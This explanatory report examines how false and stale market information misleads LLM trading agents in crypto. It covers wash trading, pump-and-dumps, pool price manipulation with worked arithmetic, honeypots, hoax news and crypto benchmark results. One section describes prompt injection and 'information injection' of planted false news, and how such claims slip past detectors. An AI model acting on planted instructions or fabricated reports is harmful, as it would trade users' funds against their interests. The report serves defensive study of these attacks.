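# Misleading and fast-changing market information as a test for LLM agents

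## What market agents read, and why crypto became a test

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools. It can search the web, query a database or submit an order, read the result, and choose its next step. In financial markets, some agents answer analysts' questions and others trade. Brokers began giving agents access to customer accounts in 2026. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a trial at Robinhood that lets customers connect agents from other companies, and reports that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a service through which AI assistants trade and move money (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*).

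Market agents rely on information from other people, some of whom gain when an agent gets it wrong. Much of the honest information is out of date within minutes. Researchers study how often bad or outdated information changes what an agent does, and they have done a good deal of this work in cryptocurrency ("crypto") markets. A crypto token is a digital asset whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers with no bank or registrar in charge. On-chain data are the transactions, balances and program states in that ledger. The programs, called smart contracts, can hold and move tokens automatically. Decentralized finance (DeFi) is lending, trading and similar business that runs on smart contracts.

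### From a question to an order

Suppose a user asks an agent whether to buy a token called wARB. This is an actual scam token, used as an example in *How to identify scam tokens*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website. Its name suggests a version of ARB, the genuine token of an organization called Arbitrum.

The model receives the question, standing instructions, and a list of tools. It writes a request to use one of the tools, such as a price lookup. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or runs out of steps.

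Suppose the agent next queries a blockchain explorer, a website that displays the ledger in readable form. It finds that an address publicly tagged "Arbitrum Foundation: Deployer" holds about 16% of all wARB. The tag is correct, and the address did launch ARB. An agent that stops here seems to have good reason to recommend buying wARB. Checking the depth of the market would show that even a tiny purchase moves the price by over 90%, because hardly anyone has put real money into its market. An agent that only advises would then write a warning, while one with access to the user's funds has to decide whether to send an irreversible transaction.

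Designs differ in how much of this information the agent chooses for itself. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, gave each model 23 tools, from web search to blockchain databases, and let it choose among them. The trading agent that Wang and Saxena built makes a single call to its model, which receives prices, technical indicators and news text together and returns BUY, SELL or HOLD, a number of shares, and two prices at which to close the position. *Agent4Crypto* (2026) divides the reading among four agents, one each for on-chain counts, price indicators, news from a single outlet, and price charts. ElizaOS, an open-source framework that Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, also has a memory. Some components put wallet balances, prices and past conversation into the prompt, the model selects an action such as a token swap,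 and other components then update the memory.

These choices affect what can go wrong. An agent that picks its own tools may pick a poor source. An agent with fixed inputs cannot check anything, and an agent with a memory may carry a false reading into later decisions.

Many products described as agents do less than this. Yu and colleagues surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label and selected ten investment projects to examine closely. As of November 2025, only three of the ten actively traded pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

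### Who writes the sources, and how fast they age

**Price feeds** deliver recent prices to programs. Traders in effect write these feeds, because providers compute prices from the record of every purchase and sale. According to GeckoTerminal's *Introduction*, the service takes in all trades on a network, and tokens missing from the more selective CoinGecko list may be spam. CoinGecko's *How often does data get updated or refreshed* gives an age of one to five minutes for most data and 30 seconds for simple prices on paid plans. Some feeds are faster. In December 2025, CoinGecko removed a 10-second delay from three on-chain services, according to its *Real-Time Data Update* (2025).

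A known delay in market data is manageable, but a number with no indication of its age is a worse problem. In August 2026 CoinGecko's *Changelog* (2026) announced that the company had stopped updating two blocks of data, on a coin's social-media following and its software development, but would keep including them in the service's replies for another two weeks. A program whose owner missed the notice went on receiving plausible figures that were no longer being updated. The same log describes a recalculation of historical prices that summer, after which a query about a fixed past moment may return a slightly different number than before.

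**News and social posts** come from the widest range of writers. Editors vouch for some news, but agents also take in press-release wires and scraped summaries that nobody has fact-checked, and anyone with an account can write a post. Even an established source can carry false reports. Wang and Saxena cite an example from April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. They estimate that a news advantage stays tradable for seconds to minutes.

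**Blockchain explorers** show whatever users have put on the ledger, and any Ethereum user can launch a token under any name, including one already in use. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *CryptoBench* that transactions confirm every few seconds, so a wallet balance may be wrong by the time an agent reports it. Explorers do some filtering. Lee explains in *Masked Token Name and Symbol* that Etherscan, an Ethereum explorer, hides the names of certain tokens with unknown reputation. This can also hide the names of genuine projects, which then have to ask for them to be restored.

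**DeFi dashboards** summarize ledger data as statistics. The best known is total value locked, the value of the assets that users have deposited in a service, which many readers take as a sign of the service's size. To compute it, a dashboard multiplies the quantity of each deposited token by its price and sums the results. Chainlink's *What is Total Value Locked (TVL)* gives a simple example in which 10,000 tokens at $10 each make $100,000. If the price halves, so does the total, even if nobody withdraws anything.

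According to DefiLlama's *Frequently Asked Questions*, total value locked is updated hourly, but the web pages may run up to an hour behind the data service. An agent that reads the page can therefore get a different answer from one that queries the service. Outside contributors, who may well be the service's own developers, often write the code that calculates each DeFi service's total, and DefiLlama's staff review it. *How is Total Value Locked Computed in Decentralized Finance* (Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues, 2026) recorded what this code did for 939 services on Ethereum in January 2024. For 10.5% of them, the code fetched data from external servers, so an outsider cannot reproduce the total from the ledger, and 9.4% involved tokens that mimic the name or symbol of well-known assets. By mid-2026, published totals for all of Ethereum ranged from about $60 billion to $170 billion depending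 on the method, so an agent can copy one figure correctly and still differ from another source by a factor of nearly three.

Smart contracts cannot look up outside facts, so services called **oracles** write prices and other facts onto the blockchain for them. At Chainlink, a large provider, independent operators collect prices from many sources, and the network publishes a combined value. It updates that value only when the price has moved past a set threshold or a timer has run out, and some timers last several hours. Ten crypto feeds on Ethereum in Chainlink's *Data Feeds* listing have thresholds between 0.25% and 2%. With a 2% threshold, a token could fall from $1.00 to $0.985 while the oracle still showed $1.00 until the timer ran out. Few people can write to an oracle directly, but its inputs come from open markets. Chainlink's *Selecting Quality Data Feeds* warns that assets with little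 trading are exposed to price manipulation. An oracle that reports its inputs accurately will pass on a manipulated price.

### Adversarial and time-sensitive information

Information is adversarial, not just noisy, when someone profits from the reader's errors. A careless data provider makes mistakes that benefit nobody in particular, but someone selling a worthless token chooses false claims that will make others buy it, and can try again if the first attempt fails. An agent's accuracy on honest data is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle deliberately misleading information.

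An information environment is time-sensitive when the right answer changes before or while the agent works. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the agent, as when a dashboard updates every hour. When grading answers, Guo and colleagues accept figures such as prices and total value locked within 5% of the reference answer, since the true value may shift while an agent is fetching it.

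Information can be misleading without changing quickly. wARB, for example, will be just as counterfeit next year. In trading, though, the two properties tend to occur together, and this creates a conflict because the usual remedy for suspect information is to check it, which takes time. Wang and Saxena point out that trading systems that make many model calls already spend minutes on a decision, by which time the news may have lost its value. An agent therefore has to act on the first report or risk reaching the right answer too late.

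### Why researchers chose crypto

Crypto markets are an extreme case of both misleading and fast-changing information, and researchers do not have to create these conditions artificially. Anyone can take part under a pseudonym, and no central authority can stop someone from launching a misleading token. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) cites studies of pump-and-dump schemes, wash trading and several other kinds of manipulation. Transfers are final, so no bank will refund money an agent loses by mistake. Crypto also trades all 168 hours of the week, compared with 32.5 regular trading hours for the US stock market.

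Crypto is a hostile market to trade in, but it also has a public record that researchers can use to check answers. Outsiders may be unable to confirm a company's private sales, but they can look up a token transfer. A blockchain stores transactions in numbered batches called blocks, so a question can refer to a specific moment by naming a block. Dai and colleagues tie their questions to block numbers or timestamps so that the correct answers stay the same as the market changes and other researchers can verify them.

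There is also a commercial motive for using crypto. *AI Trading* (2026) argues that crypto may suit LLM agents especially well, because news moves its prices more than it moves stock prices and because much of the relevant information is text. If text moves crypto prices more, people can also profit more from writing false text.

It is less certain that results from crypto carry over to other fields. Dai and colleagues hold that success on their benchmark would justify high confidence in any domain where adversaries exploit weaknesses. This seems too strong. Their questions also require familiarity with specialist tools, so an agent may fail because it doesn't know the tools, even if nobody deceived it. An agent that succeeds has shown it can use a public ledger, which a hospital or a law office does not have. Experiments outside crypto, such as Wang and Saxena's on 15 US stocks, are a useful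 check.

### A true record can be a false signal

Dai and colleagues describe blockchain data as "immutable, verifiable ground truth". That is fair for a question like "how many tokens did this address send?", but an agent can go wrong when it uses the same data to answer a different question, such as whether people want the token.

Someone who owns two wallets can sell the same token back and forth between them 500 times. The ledger correctly lists all 500 trades, but the demand they seem to show does not exist. This is called wash trading, and it has distorted dashboards as well as misled people. DefiLlama used to rank options markets by notional value, the value of the assets that the options cover. Traders then traded with themselves in options that had a huge notional value and a tiny premium, the price a buyer pays. This inflated the figures until DefiLlama switched to ranking by premiums.

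The ledger does not record why a trade was made or who or what decided to make it. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to establish whether supposed trading agents were really trading. Four of their ten projects had public addresses with transactions anyone could inspect, but the researchers could not tell whether software had started the transactions or a person had signed them by hand.

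The gap between what the ledger shows and what a reader might infer from it is even wider for wARB. A token's balances are entries in its own smart contract, so the developer can assign 16% of the supply to a reputable address whose owner never asked for it. The contract can also log transfers that no holder ordered. The ledger shows that the program ran and wrote those entries, not that Arbitrum wanted the token, as a hasty reader of the explorer's page would assume.

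### False evidence and false instructions

An attacker can mislead an agent through what it reads in two ways. Prompt injection places instructions in the text so that the agent follows them instead of its user. This is an attack because, as *On Task, Off Track* (2026) explains, an agent should rank its developer's instructions above its user's, and its user's above anything in outside content, so a web page has no authority to change the task. Information injection, Wang and Saxena's term, places false or slanted evidence where the agent will read it but gives no orders. For example, if an agent assigned to trade on news reads a fabricated report that a chief executive has been arrested and sells, it is still doing its assigned task.

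Wang and Saxena consider an attacker who can only post text in public. The attacker does not know which model the agent runs on and cannot access its instructions or brokerage account.

The distinction matters for protection because the common defences look for commands. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) discusses DataSentinel, a detector that plants its own instruction and raises an alarm if the suspect text diverts the model from it. A false claim doesn't divert the model, so it doesn't trigger the alarm. Another method marks outside text as untrusted to help the model distinguish it from real instructions, but a trading agent still has to use that text because it contains the news. False claims do not always work. The same paper cites a test by Thornton (2026) in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts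 of eight code-reviewing models. Being able to inspect the code may have helped those models. An agent reading about an arrest has only the report, unless it looks for another source.

Experiments on both kinds of attack usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the planted material changes the agent's decision. Wang and Saxena first run their agent on ordinary inputs and record its decision. Then they add the planted item, run the agent ten times, and count the runs in which the action or the number of shares differs. If an agent that would have held its position sells in six of the ten runs, the rate is 60%. Any change counts, even one the attacker did not want. A low rate can also mislead, since an agent that ignored all news would score zero but miss real events such as an arrest.

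## How trades, prices and news are made misleading in real markets

Traders faked demand, manipulated prices and planted news long before LLM agents began reading market data, and most of the false signals that now reach agents are of these same kinds. Nearly all the victims in the measured cases were people or simpler trading programs, but the cases are still useful for thinking about agents because they show what a manipulated market looks like to an outsider and how little some false signals cost to produce.

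### Fake demand

Outsiders see wash trading only as volume. Other traders read that volume as a sign of interest and place real orders in response, as *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (2025) explains. Exchanges can also gain from wash trading, because their public rankings depend heavily on the volume they report. Most large exchanges stop an account from trading with itself, but a trader can get around this by opening several accounts.

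On a centralized exchange, a company matches the orders on its own computers, and outsiders see trades without seeing who made them. They therefore have to infer wash trading from statistics. Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, did this for 29 exchanges, using trades in four major cryptocurrencies from July to November 2019. They used three tests:

- Whether the first digits of trade sizes follow Benford's law, a pattern common in natural data, in which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9.
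- Whether sizes cluster at round numbers, as they do when people choose them.
- Whether very large trades are about as frequent as in ordinary financial markets.

Exchanges with a New York license showed the expected patterns, but unregulated exchanges often did not. The lesser-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 60% of the tests.

Cong and colleagues estimated how much volume was fake by comparing round and unrounded trade sizes, because programs that generate wash trades tend to produce unrounded sizes like 0.48317. As an invented example, suppose licensed exchanges show three units of unrounded volume for every unit of round volume, and another exchange shows fifteen. The method would treat the extra twelve units as fake, which is 75% of that exchange's total. The actual estimates for unregulated exchanges averaged 77.5%.

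The 77.5% estimate assumes that licensed exchanges are a fair benchmark. Legitimate trading programs also use unrounded sizes, and if they were more common on unregulated exchanges, the method would count some of their trades as fake. Cong and colleagues ran further checks for this problem. There is also some direct evidence of fake trading, since the Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted in 2020 to about 840,000 wash trades. Exchanges had a clear motive to inflate volume, because one that faked 70% of its reported volume rose 46 places in the rankings. But the data are seven years old, and several ranking sites stopped relying on volume alone after the study began to circulate, so the estimate is not a reliable guide to any exchange today.

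Newer estimates for decentralized exchanges, where trades go through smart contracts and appear on the ledger, are far lower. Traders there mostly trade with a pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and swaps one for the other at a price it calculates. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), the analytics company Chainalysis searched three blockchains for two patterns. In one, an address repeatedly bought and sold nearly equal amounts within 25 blocks, or about five minutes. In the other, a single controller funded five or more addresses whose purchases and sales in a pool nearly cancelled out. The first pattern accounted for $704 million of trading in 2024 and the second for $1.87 billion. Each came to less than 0.05% of decentralized trading in November of that year.

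Chainalysis's $2.57 billion total probably doesn't mean that wash trading has almost disappeared. The company looked at different markets, where traders pay a network fee on every fake trade, and its criteria are narrow. The first criterion misses a trader who waits ten minutes between buying and selling. Chainalysis calls the total an upper bound because the two patterns may overlap, but that bound covers only the wash trading its two searches can find.

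Fake trades can also make up a large share of one token's volume even when the average across tokens is low. Chainalysis describes a service that sold $100,000 of fake volume, delivered within a day, for 0.212 ETH (Ethereum's own currency). Over four days in July, this service's trades made up about 43% of one token's volume on Uniswap, a decentralized exchange.

One warning sign of wash trading is a jump in volume with hardly any change in price. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), Mongardini and Mei looked for days on which the volume of a meme coin (a token that trades on a joke or a trend) rose by more than 500% while its price moved by less than 5%. They then examined the individual transactions and found strong evidence of wash trading in 1,014 cases, or 31% of the suspected cases. An agent that raised an alarm at every such jump would therefore have had strong evidence for fewer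 than one in three of its alarms. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) warns that a common source of funds among wallets doesn't prove wash trading either.

Investigators can get closer to proof by posing as customers. Kaiko's *Bitcoin's Path to Sustainability* recounts how a company created by the FBI issued a token called NexFundAI in May 2024, and how US authorities later charged eighteen people and firms. Some of the accused had offered wash trading as a service to token issuers.

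Reported volume can also be badly wrong when nobody is cheating. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) used nearly two years of hourly data on three cryptocurrencies from Yahoo Finance. About half of the hours showed zero volume, although the price moved in every one of them. An agent that took those zeros literally would have wrongly concluded that nobody traded in those hours.

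**Pump-and-dump schemes** combine fake demand with promotion. The organizers hold a large share of a little-traded token, promote it on social media, and sell to the buyers who arrive. The false signal is a rising price and a lot of chatter, which a genuine success also produces in its first hours.

*The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* counts 74,037 suspected pump-and-dump schemes among tokens launched in 2024, or 3.59% of about 2.06 million. Fewer than half of those tokens reached a decentralized exchange, and the suspected schemes make up about 8.5% of the ones that did, which is the more relevant figure for an agent deciding what to buy. Chainalysis counted a token only if someone had added money to its pool and later withdrawn at least 65% of the pool's value, leaving it inactive. This method catches creators who empty the pool but misses groups that only buy early and sell late. In 94% of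 the suspected pools, the address that created the pool also emptied it.

At least three quarters of the suspected schemes lasted less than a day, so an agent using a dashboard that updates hourly may see only a few readings before the money is gone.

### What one large purchase does to a price

A single purchase can be enough to produce a false price in a small pool, whereas faking demand takes many trades. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Many pools follow the rule x·y = k, where x is the amount of ETH, y is the amount of USDC, and k must stay the same after every trade. Here k is 2,000,000,000, and the quoted price of one ETH is y/x, or 2,000 USDC.

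A trader now buys ETH with 1,000,000 USDC. Leaving out fees:

- The pool's USDC rises to 3,000,000.
- Its ETH must fall to 2,000,000,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 666.67.
- The trader receives the other 333.33 ETH, at an average price of 3,000.
- The new quoted price is 3,000,000 ÷ 666.67 = 4,500.

ETH still costs about $2,000 everywhere else. If the trader sells the 333.33 ETH back to the pool at once, they recover the full million minus fees. If the trader waits, anyone who notices the false price can buy ETH elsewhere for $2,000 and sell it to this pool for much more, which pushes the price back down. The trader is then left with 333.33 ETH worth about $667,000, a loss of a third of the money.

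Time-weighted average prices make use of this. They weight each price by how long it lasted. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and if the false price lasts for one block, the average over 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) is

(12 × 4,500 + 1,788 × 2,000) ÷ 1,800 ≈ 2,017.

The quoted price is wrong by 125%, and the average by less than 1%. To raise the 30-minute average to 3,000, the trader would have to hold the price at 4,500 for twelve minutes, while everyone else had a reason to sell. If the trader reverses the purchase within the same transaction, the false price lasts no time and the average doesn't move. This matters because flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, let people with little money of their own make very large purchases. Dai and colleagues list price manipulation with such loans among the hazards of crypto markets.

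The protection costs freshness, because an average can't tell a false price from a real one that has only just appeared. Suppose ETH really does fall from 2,000 to 1,500 and stays there:

| Time since the fall | Actual price | 30-minute average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 1,500 | 1,997 |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | 1,917 |
| 15 minutes | 1,500 | 1,750 |
| 30 minutes | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Fifteen minutes after the crash, an agent using the average would still overvalue ETH by $250. A fall of this size happened during a market-wide crash on October 10, 2025, when one of the three cryptocurrencies that Aldridge and colleagues followed lost more than a quarter of its value in an hour. An average over a shorter window catches up sooner but gives a brief false price more weight. With a five-minute window, the same one-block purchase would have produced a reading of 2,100.

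**Total value locked** has the same problems because it is a quantity multiplied by a price. Before the purchase, the pool in the example held $4 million of assets at its own quoted price. Afterwards it holds 666.67 ETH at $4,500 each plus 3,000,000 USDC, or $6 million in total, although only $1 million came in. A lending service with 10,000 ETH in deposits, valued at this pool's price, would appear to grow from $20 million to $45 million with no new deposits.

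The total can also rise through borrowing. Someone deposits $100, borrows $70 against it, deposits the $70, borrows again, and so on. If the dashboard doesn't subtract loans, it can count the original $100 as up to $333. Ordinary users do this to earn more interest, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean that anyone intended to deceive, and deliberate inflation is hard to count.

### Mango Markets

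The best-known case of oracle manipulation took place in October 2022. Mango Markets, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, let users borrow against the current value of their positions. Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself in contracts tied to the platform's token, MNGO, and drove up the token's price by more than 1,300% within minutes, according to BTC-ECHO's *Mango Markets*. This greatly increased the value of his positions on paper, and he used them as collateral to withdraw about $110 million of other people's crypto.

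The price that Mango's software relied on came from actual trades. The software wrongly treated that price, which had existed for a few minutes in a thin market, as the amount the collateral would fetch in a sale. An agent that values its holdings at the latest price makes the same assumption.

In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme*). Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions in May 2025, although he found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price (Beville and Rahill, *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud*, 2025). He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offenses took place in his district. Prosecutors had pointed, among other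 things, to an investor in Poughkeepsie, New York, who acted on the false price and tried to withdraw MNGO. *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (Venable, 2025) explains that this did not establish venue because the investor's reaction was not part of Eisenberg's own conduct.

The judge went further on the wire fraud charge and acquitted Eisenberg, partly because he saw no false statement. The platform, Mango, had measured the collateral on its own, and it had no terms of service for Eisenberg to break. Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that Mango's user guide did set out what borrowers had to do, including paying interest (DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

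Prosecutors accused two brothers of obtaining about $25 million from bots that profit by trading just before and after other people's orders. The brothers had attracted the bots with bait transactions and then substituted different ones. On November 16, 2026, another New York judge acquitted them, relying in part on the Mango acquittal, because the bait had not communicated anything false (Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026)). Two trial-court decisions don't settle the law, but they suggest that when a program loses money on a staged transaction, US prosecutors may struggle to prosecute it as wire fraud.

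### Tokens and addresses that pass for something else

Eisenberg needed millions of dollars to create his false price, but other deceptions cost almost nothing. A **honeypot** is a token that people can buy but not sell. Its creator writes the restriction into the token's smart contract, usually with an exception for the creator's own wallets. Since nobody else can sell, repeated purchases push the price steadily up, and the token looks popular to an agent that checks only price, volume and the number of holders.

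The best evidence that a token is not a honeypot is a successful sale by an unconnected holder. Simulating a sale also helps, although some contracts let the creator block sales later. Dai and colleagues say honeypots occur daily in crypto but give no count. Losses are hard to measure because the ledger doesn't show whether holders are unable to sell or have chosen not to.

**Look-alike addresses** work because people rarely read a blockchain address in full. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, and many wallets display only the first and last few. A scammer creates an address that resembles one the victim often pays, then sends the victim a tiny amount from it. The scammer's address now appears in the victim's transaction history, and the victim may copy it for the next payment. As with wARB, the ledger entry is genuine, but the victim draws the wrong conclusion from it.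 An agent told to "pay the same address as last time" would be choosing from the same history.

*The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* reports that money sent to such addresses grew by over 15,000% in 2024. A single very large theft in May caused most of this increase, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many people fell for the trick, though it does show how much one copied address can cost. According to Chainalysis, the scammers tend to target people with above-average balances.

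### False news that moved prices

In August 2000 a former employee of a press-release service, who had bet that shares in the networking-equipment maker Emulex would fall, sent out a fake release announcing that the company's chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. News outlets repeated the story, and the shares lost more than half their value within minutes. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) cites this hoax alongside the 2013 hijacking of an Associated Press account.

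Hilotin recalls in *When fake news meets oil markets* that stocks recovered in the Associated Press case once the report turned out to be false. Those who had sold in the meantime took the lasting losses, and any agent that sells within seconds of a headline runs the same risk.

On January 9, 2024, an intruder used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to falsely announce that the agency had approved funds that hold bitcoin. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the agency's denial. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* describes how scammers exploited the confusion with a fake SEC website that offered free tokens and emptied the wallets of people who connected to it. The SEC did approve the funds the next day.

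In April 2025, a false report that President Trump would pause tariffs began with a misunderstanding. A Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power* (2026) relays CNN's timeline of what followed. At 10:11 a.m. a post on X claimed that Trump was going to pause the tariffs, and stocks surged within minutes. CNBC then showed a banner saying that he was considering it, and Reuters repeated this, citing CNBC. The White House denied the story and stocks fell back. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause.

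An agent that wanted a second source before trading that morning would have found two reputable ones, but both reports came from the same rumor, so the second did not independently confirm the first. Corrections can also go out of date quickly. An agent that stored "the tariff pause is false" in its memory on Monday would have been wrong by Wednesday afternoon.

On March 10, 2026, during the US war with Iran, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's X account posted that the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. The White House confirmed that day that it had not (The New Republic's *Trump Energy Sec. Deletes Claim That Navy Is Escorting Oil Tankers*). US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Throws Staffer Under the Bus After Bogus Claim*. The post was deleted within minutes, and the Energy Department blamed staff for a wrong caption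 on a video.

Nobody had hacked this account, so a check that the post came from the energy secretary's office would have succeeded. Public ship trackers would not have quickly settled whether the post was true either, because some vessels were crossing the strait with their transponders switched off (TAG24's *Energy secretary says US escorted tanker through Strait of Hormuz*). It is also unclear how much of the 19% was due to the post. Oil had jumped 30% the day before and was already falling after Trump hinted that the war might end soon.

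This last difficulty applies to all the historical cases. Some sellers believed the news, while others, including automated programs, may have reacted only to the falling price. The price combines all their orders, and nobody can replay the day without the false report. Famous hoaxes are also an unrepresentative sample, since those that did not move prices are soon forgotten. The cases also cannot show how an LLM agent would have reacted. It might have sold faster than a person, or noticed that no other outlet had the story. Experiments with planted news can at least give an agent the same trading day with and without the false item.

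### How much money people lose

Estimates of the damage vary widely, partly because they count different things. Dai and colleagues justify testing agents on crypto with the figure of $30 billion lost in 2024. Their abstract attributes this sum to "exploits", and their introduction to "exploits and scams". Chainalysis's own categories for that year, in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, don't add up to it:

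| Chainalysis category, 2024 | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen funds | $2.2 billion | Thefts from crypto services and users |
| Scams | at least $9.9 billion | Money that reached known scam addresses |
| All illicit receipts | $40.9 billion | The above plus ransomware, drug markets, sanctioned parties and more |
| Suspected wash trading | up to $2.57 billion | Trading volume, not losses |

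Thefts and scams together come to about $12 billion, or 40% of the figure that Dai and colleagues give. The $40.9 billion in illicit receipts is larger than their figure, but much of it is not a loss to anyone in the market, because it includes payments such as bitcoin spent on drugs.

Chainalysis's figures are minimums that rise as the company identifies more addresses. Its total for 2023 rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. For 2024, it suggested that scams might eventually pass $12 billion, and Levin (2025) told a US Senate committee to expect more than $51 billion for all illicit receipts. Even with the higher scam figure, thefts and scams would total only about $14 billion, less than half of $30 billion.

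The totals for 2025 are higher. Burns Koven (2026), also testifying to the Senate, cited an estimate of $17 billion for scams. Crypto Valley Journal's *Crypto crime explodes* (2026) reports $154 billion for all illicit receipts, but that total is high mainly because of a surge in transactions with sanctioned parties, which has little to do with deception.

Only a small part of these sums involves the kind of false market information an agent reads. Chainalysis attributes about half of the scam money in 2024 to schemes that promised high returns, and another third to "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends the victim over weeks or months before suggesting an investment. The remaining $1.6 billion or so covers every other kind of scam, including look-alike addresses. Among the thefts, the largest share came from stolen private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet, which let a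 thief take the funds without misleading anyone about a price.

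## Benchmarks that send agents to live crypto sources

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same work. In several crypto benchmarks, agents search real sources to answer the kind of question a junior analyst gets, such as how many tokens a website launched last month. These benchmarks test whether an agent finds the right figure when a wrong one may be easier to find. This step comes before trading, which the agents don't do.

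The boldest claims come from CAIA, short for Crypto AI Agent Benchmark, which Dai and colleagues published in 2025.

### How 10,000 questions became 178

Dai and colleagues started with more than 10,000 questions from over 3,000 crypto users and cut them down in stages:

- An LLM removed questions that were off-topic, ambiguous, trivial or unanswerable, and rated the rest. The top 15%, about 1,000 questions, went forward.
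- 92 specialists reviewed 50 questions each, so that every question had at least four reviews. The researchers dropped each question's highest and lowest marks, kept the 200 best questions, and removed near-duplicates. That left 186.
- They rewrote the questions to refer to a specific block or time.
- They checked that a repeatable series of tool calls produced each answer, and dropped the questions that failed. That left 178.

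The last check rules out missing data as the reason for a wrong answer. But it also removes the messiest questions, where sources contradict each other and even an expert can't be sure which is right. Agents in real markets face many such questions.

Of the 178 questions, 77 are about transactions on the ledger, 49 are about evaluating projects, and 23 are about the rules for issuing a token and rewarding its holders. The other 29 cover trends, general knowledge, or a mix of topics.

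Seventeen models took the test twice, once from memory and once with 23 tools. Each time they answered every question in five separate runs, and the main score uses the majority answer. These are six of the results:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 19.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13.5% | 57.3% |
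| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.5% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.8% | 17.4% |

All 17 models scored between 12% and 28% without tools. Tools helped nearly all of them, but very unevenly, so knowing about crypto and being able to look things up seem to be separate abilities. GPT-OSS 120B, a model that anyone can download, ranked near the bottom without tools and second with them, at less than a cent per question. Claude Opus 4 cost $1.11 per question and scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-best score without tools but only a middling one with them, and DeepSeek R1 did worse with tools than without.

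Dai and colleagues compare GPT-5's 67.4% with an average of 80% for 16 people from university blockchain clubs and young companies, who also had tools. These people answered only a 10% sample, or about 18 questions, while GPT-5's score covers all 178. With so few questions, the choice of questions alone gives the human average a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of up to nine points, and the gap is under 13. The people were probably better than GPT-5, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

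### Where the agents looked

The models made 23,463 tool calls. Google searches made up 49.6% of them and Twitter searches 5.9%. Specialized blockchain tools, which query the ledger or services built on it, made up 35.6%. The rest opened web pages or ran code.

Dai and colleagues call this a "tool selection catastrophe" because the agents preferred web search, where anyone can write the results, to ledger records that nobody can alter. The counts alone don't justify the phrase. Searching first is often sensible, for instance to find a token's contract address before querying the ledger. For the 49 questions about projects, the researchers checked the answers against project documentation, which is on the web. The counts also don't show which source an answer relied on, since one ledger query may settle a question while a search may take five attempts.

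Agents were right 40.7% of the time when they used Twitter search with other tools, but only 6.6% of the time when they used it alone. Direct ledger queries stayed accurate when used alone. These results are consistent with posts being a poor source, but agents may also have fallen back on Twitter alone for questions they were already getting wrong.

The clearest case of bad source choice is a question about how many tokens were launched each month on Pump.fun, a site where people create meme coins. One call to a tool that draws on DefiLlama would have returned the figure, and the agents had access to the tool's documentation. All 17 models failed, and none tried DefiLlama or any other blockchain tool. They searched the web and found outdated blog posts, narrowed the search and found speculation on social media, then tried Twitter, and finally put together a wrong answer from what they had.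 This is one question out of 178, and the researchers chose it as an illustration, but it is unlikely that all 17 models failed by chance.

More searching doesn't reliably make agents more accurate. Across the models in CAIA, tool use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, but that may only be because better models use tools more. The pattern also doesn't hold in *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell what might move a stock. GPT-5.4 mini ran 2,115 searches, more than twice as many as GPT-5.5, and scored 17 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 ran only 206 searches and came close to the accuracy of GPT-5.4, which ran 2,041.

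### Did anyone deceive the agents?

Dai and colleagues say that the agents choose poor sources and also fall for manipulation on social media and misinformation written to rank high in search results.

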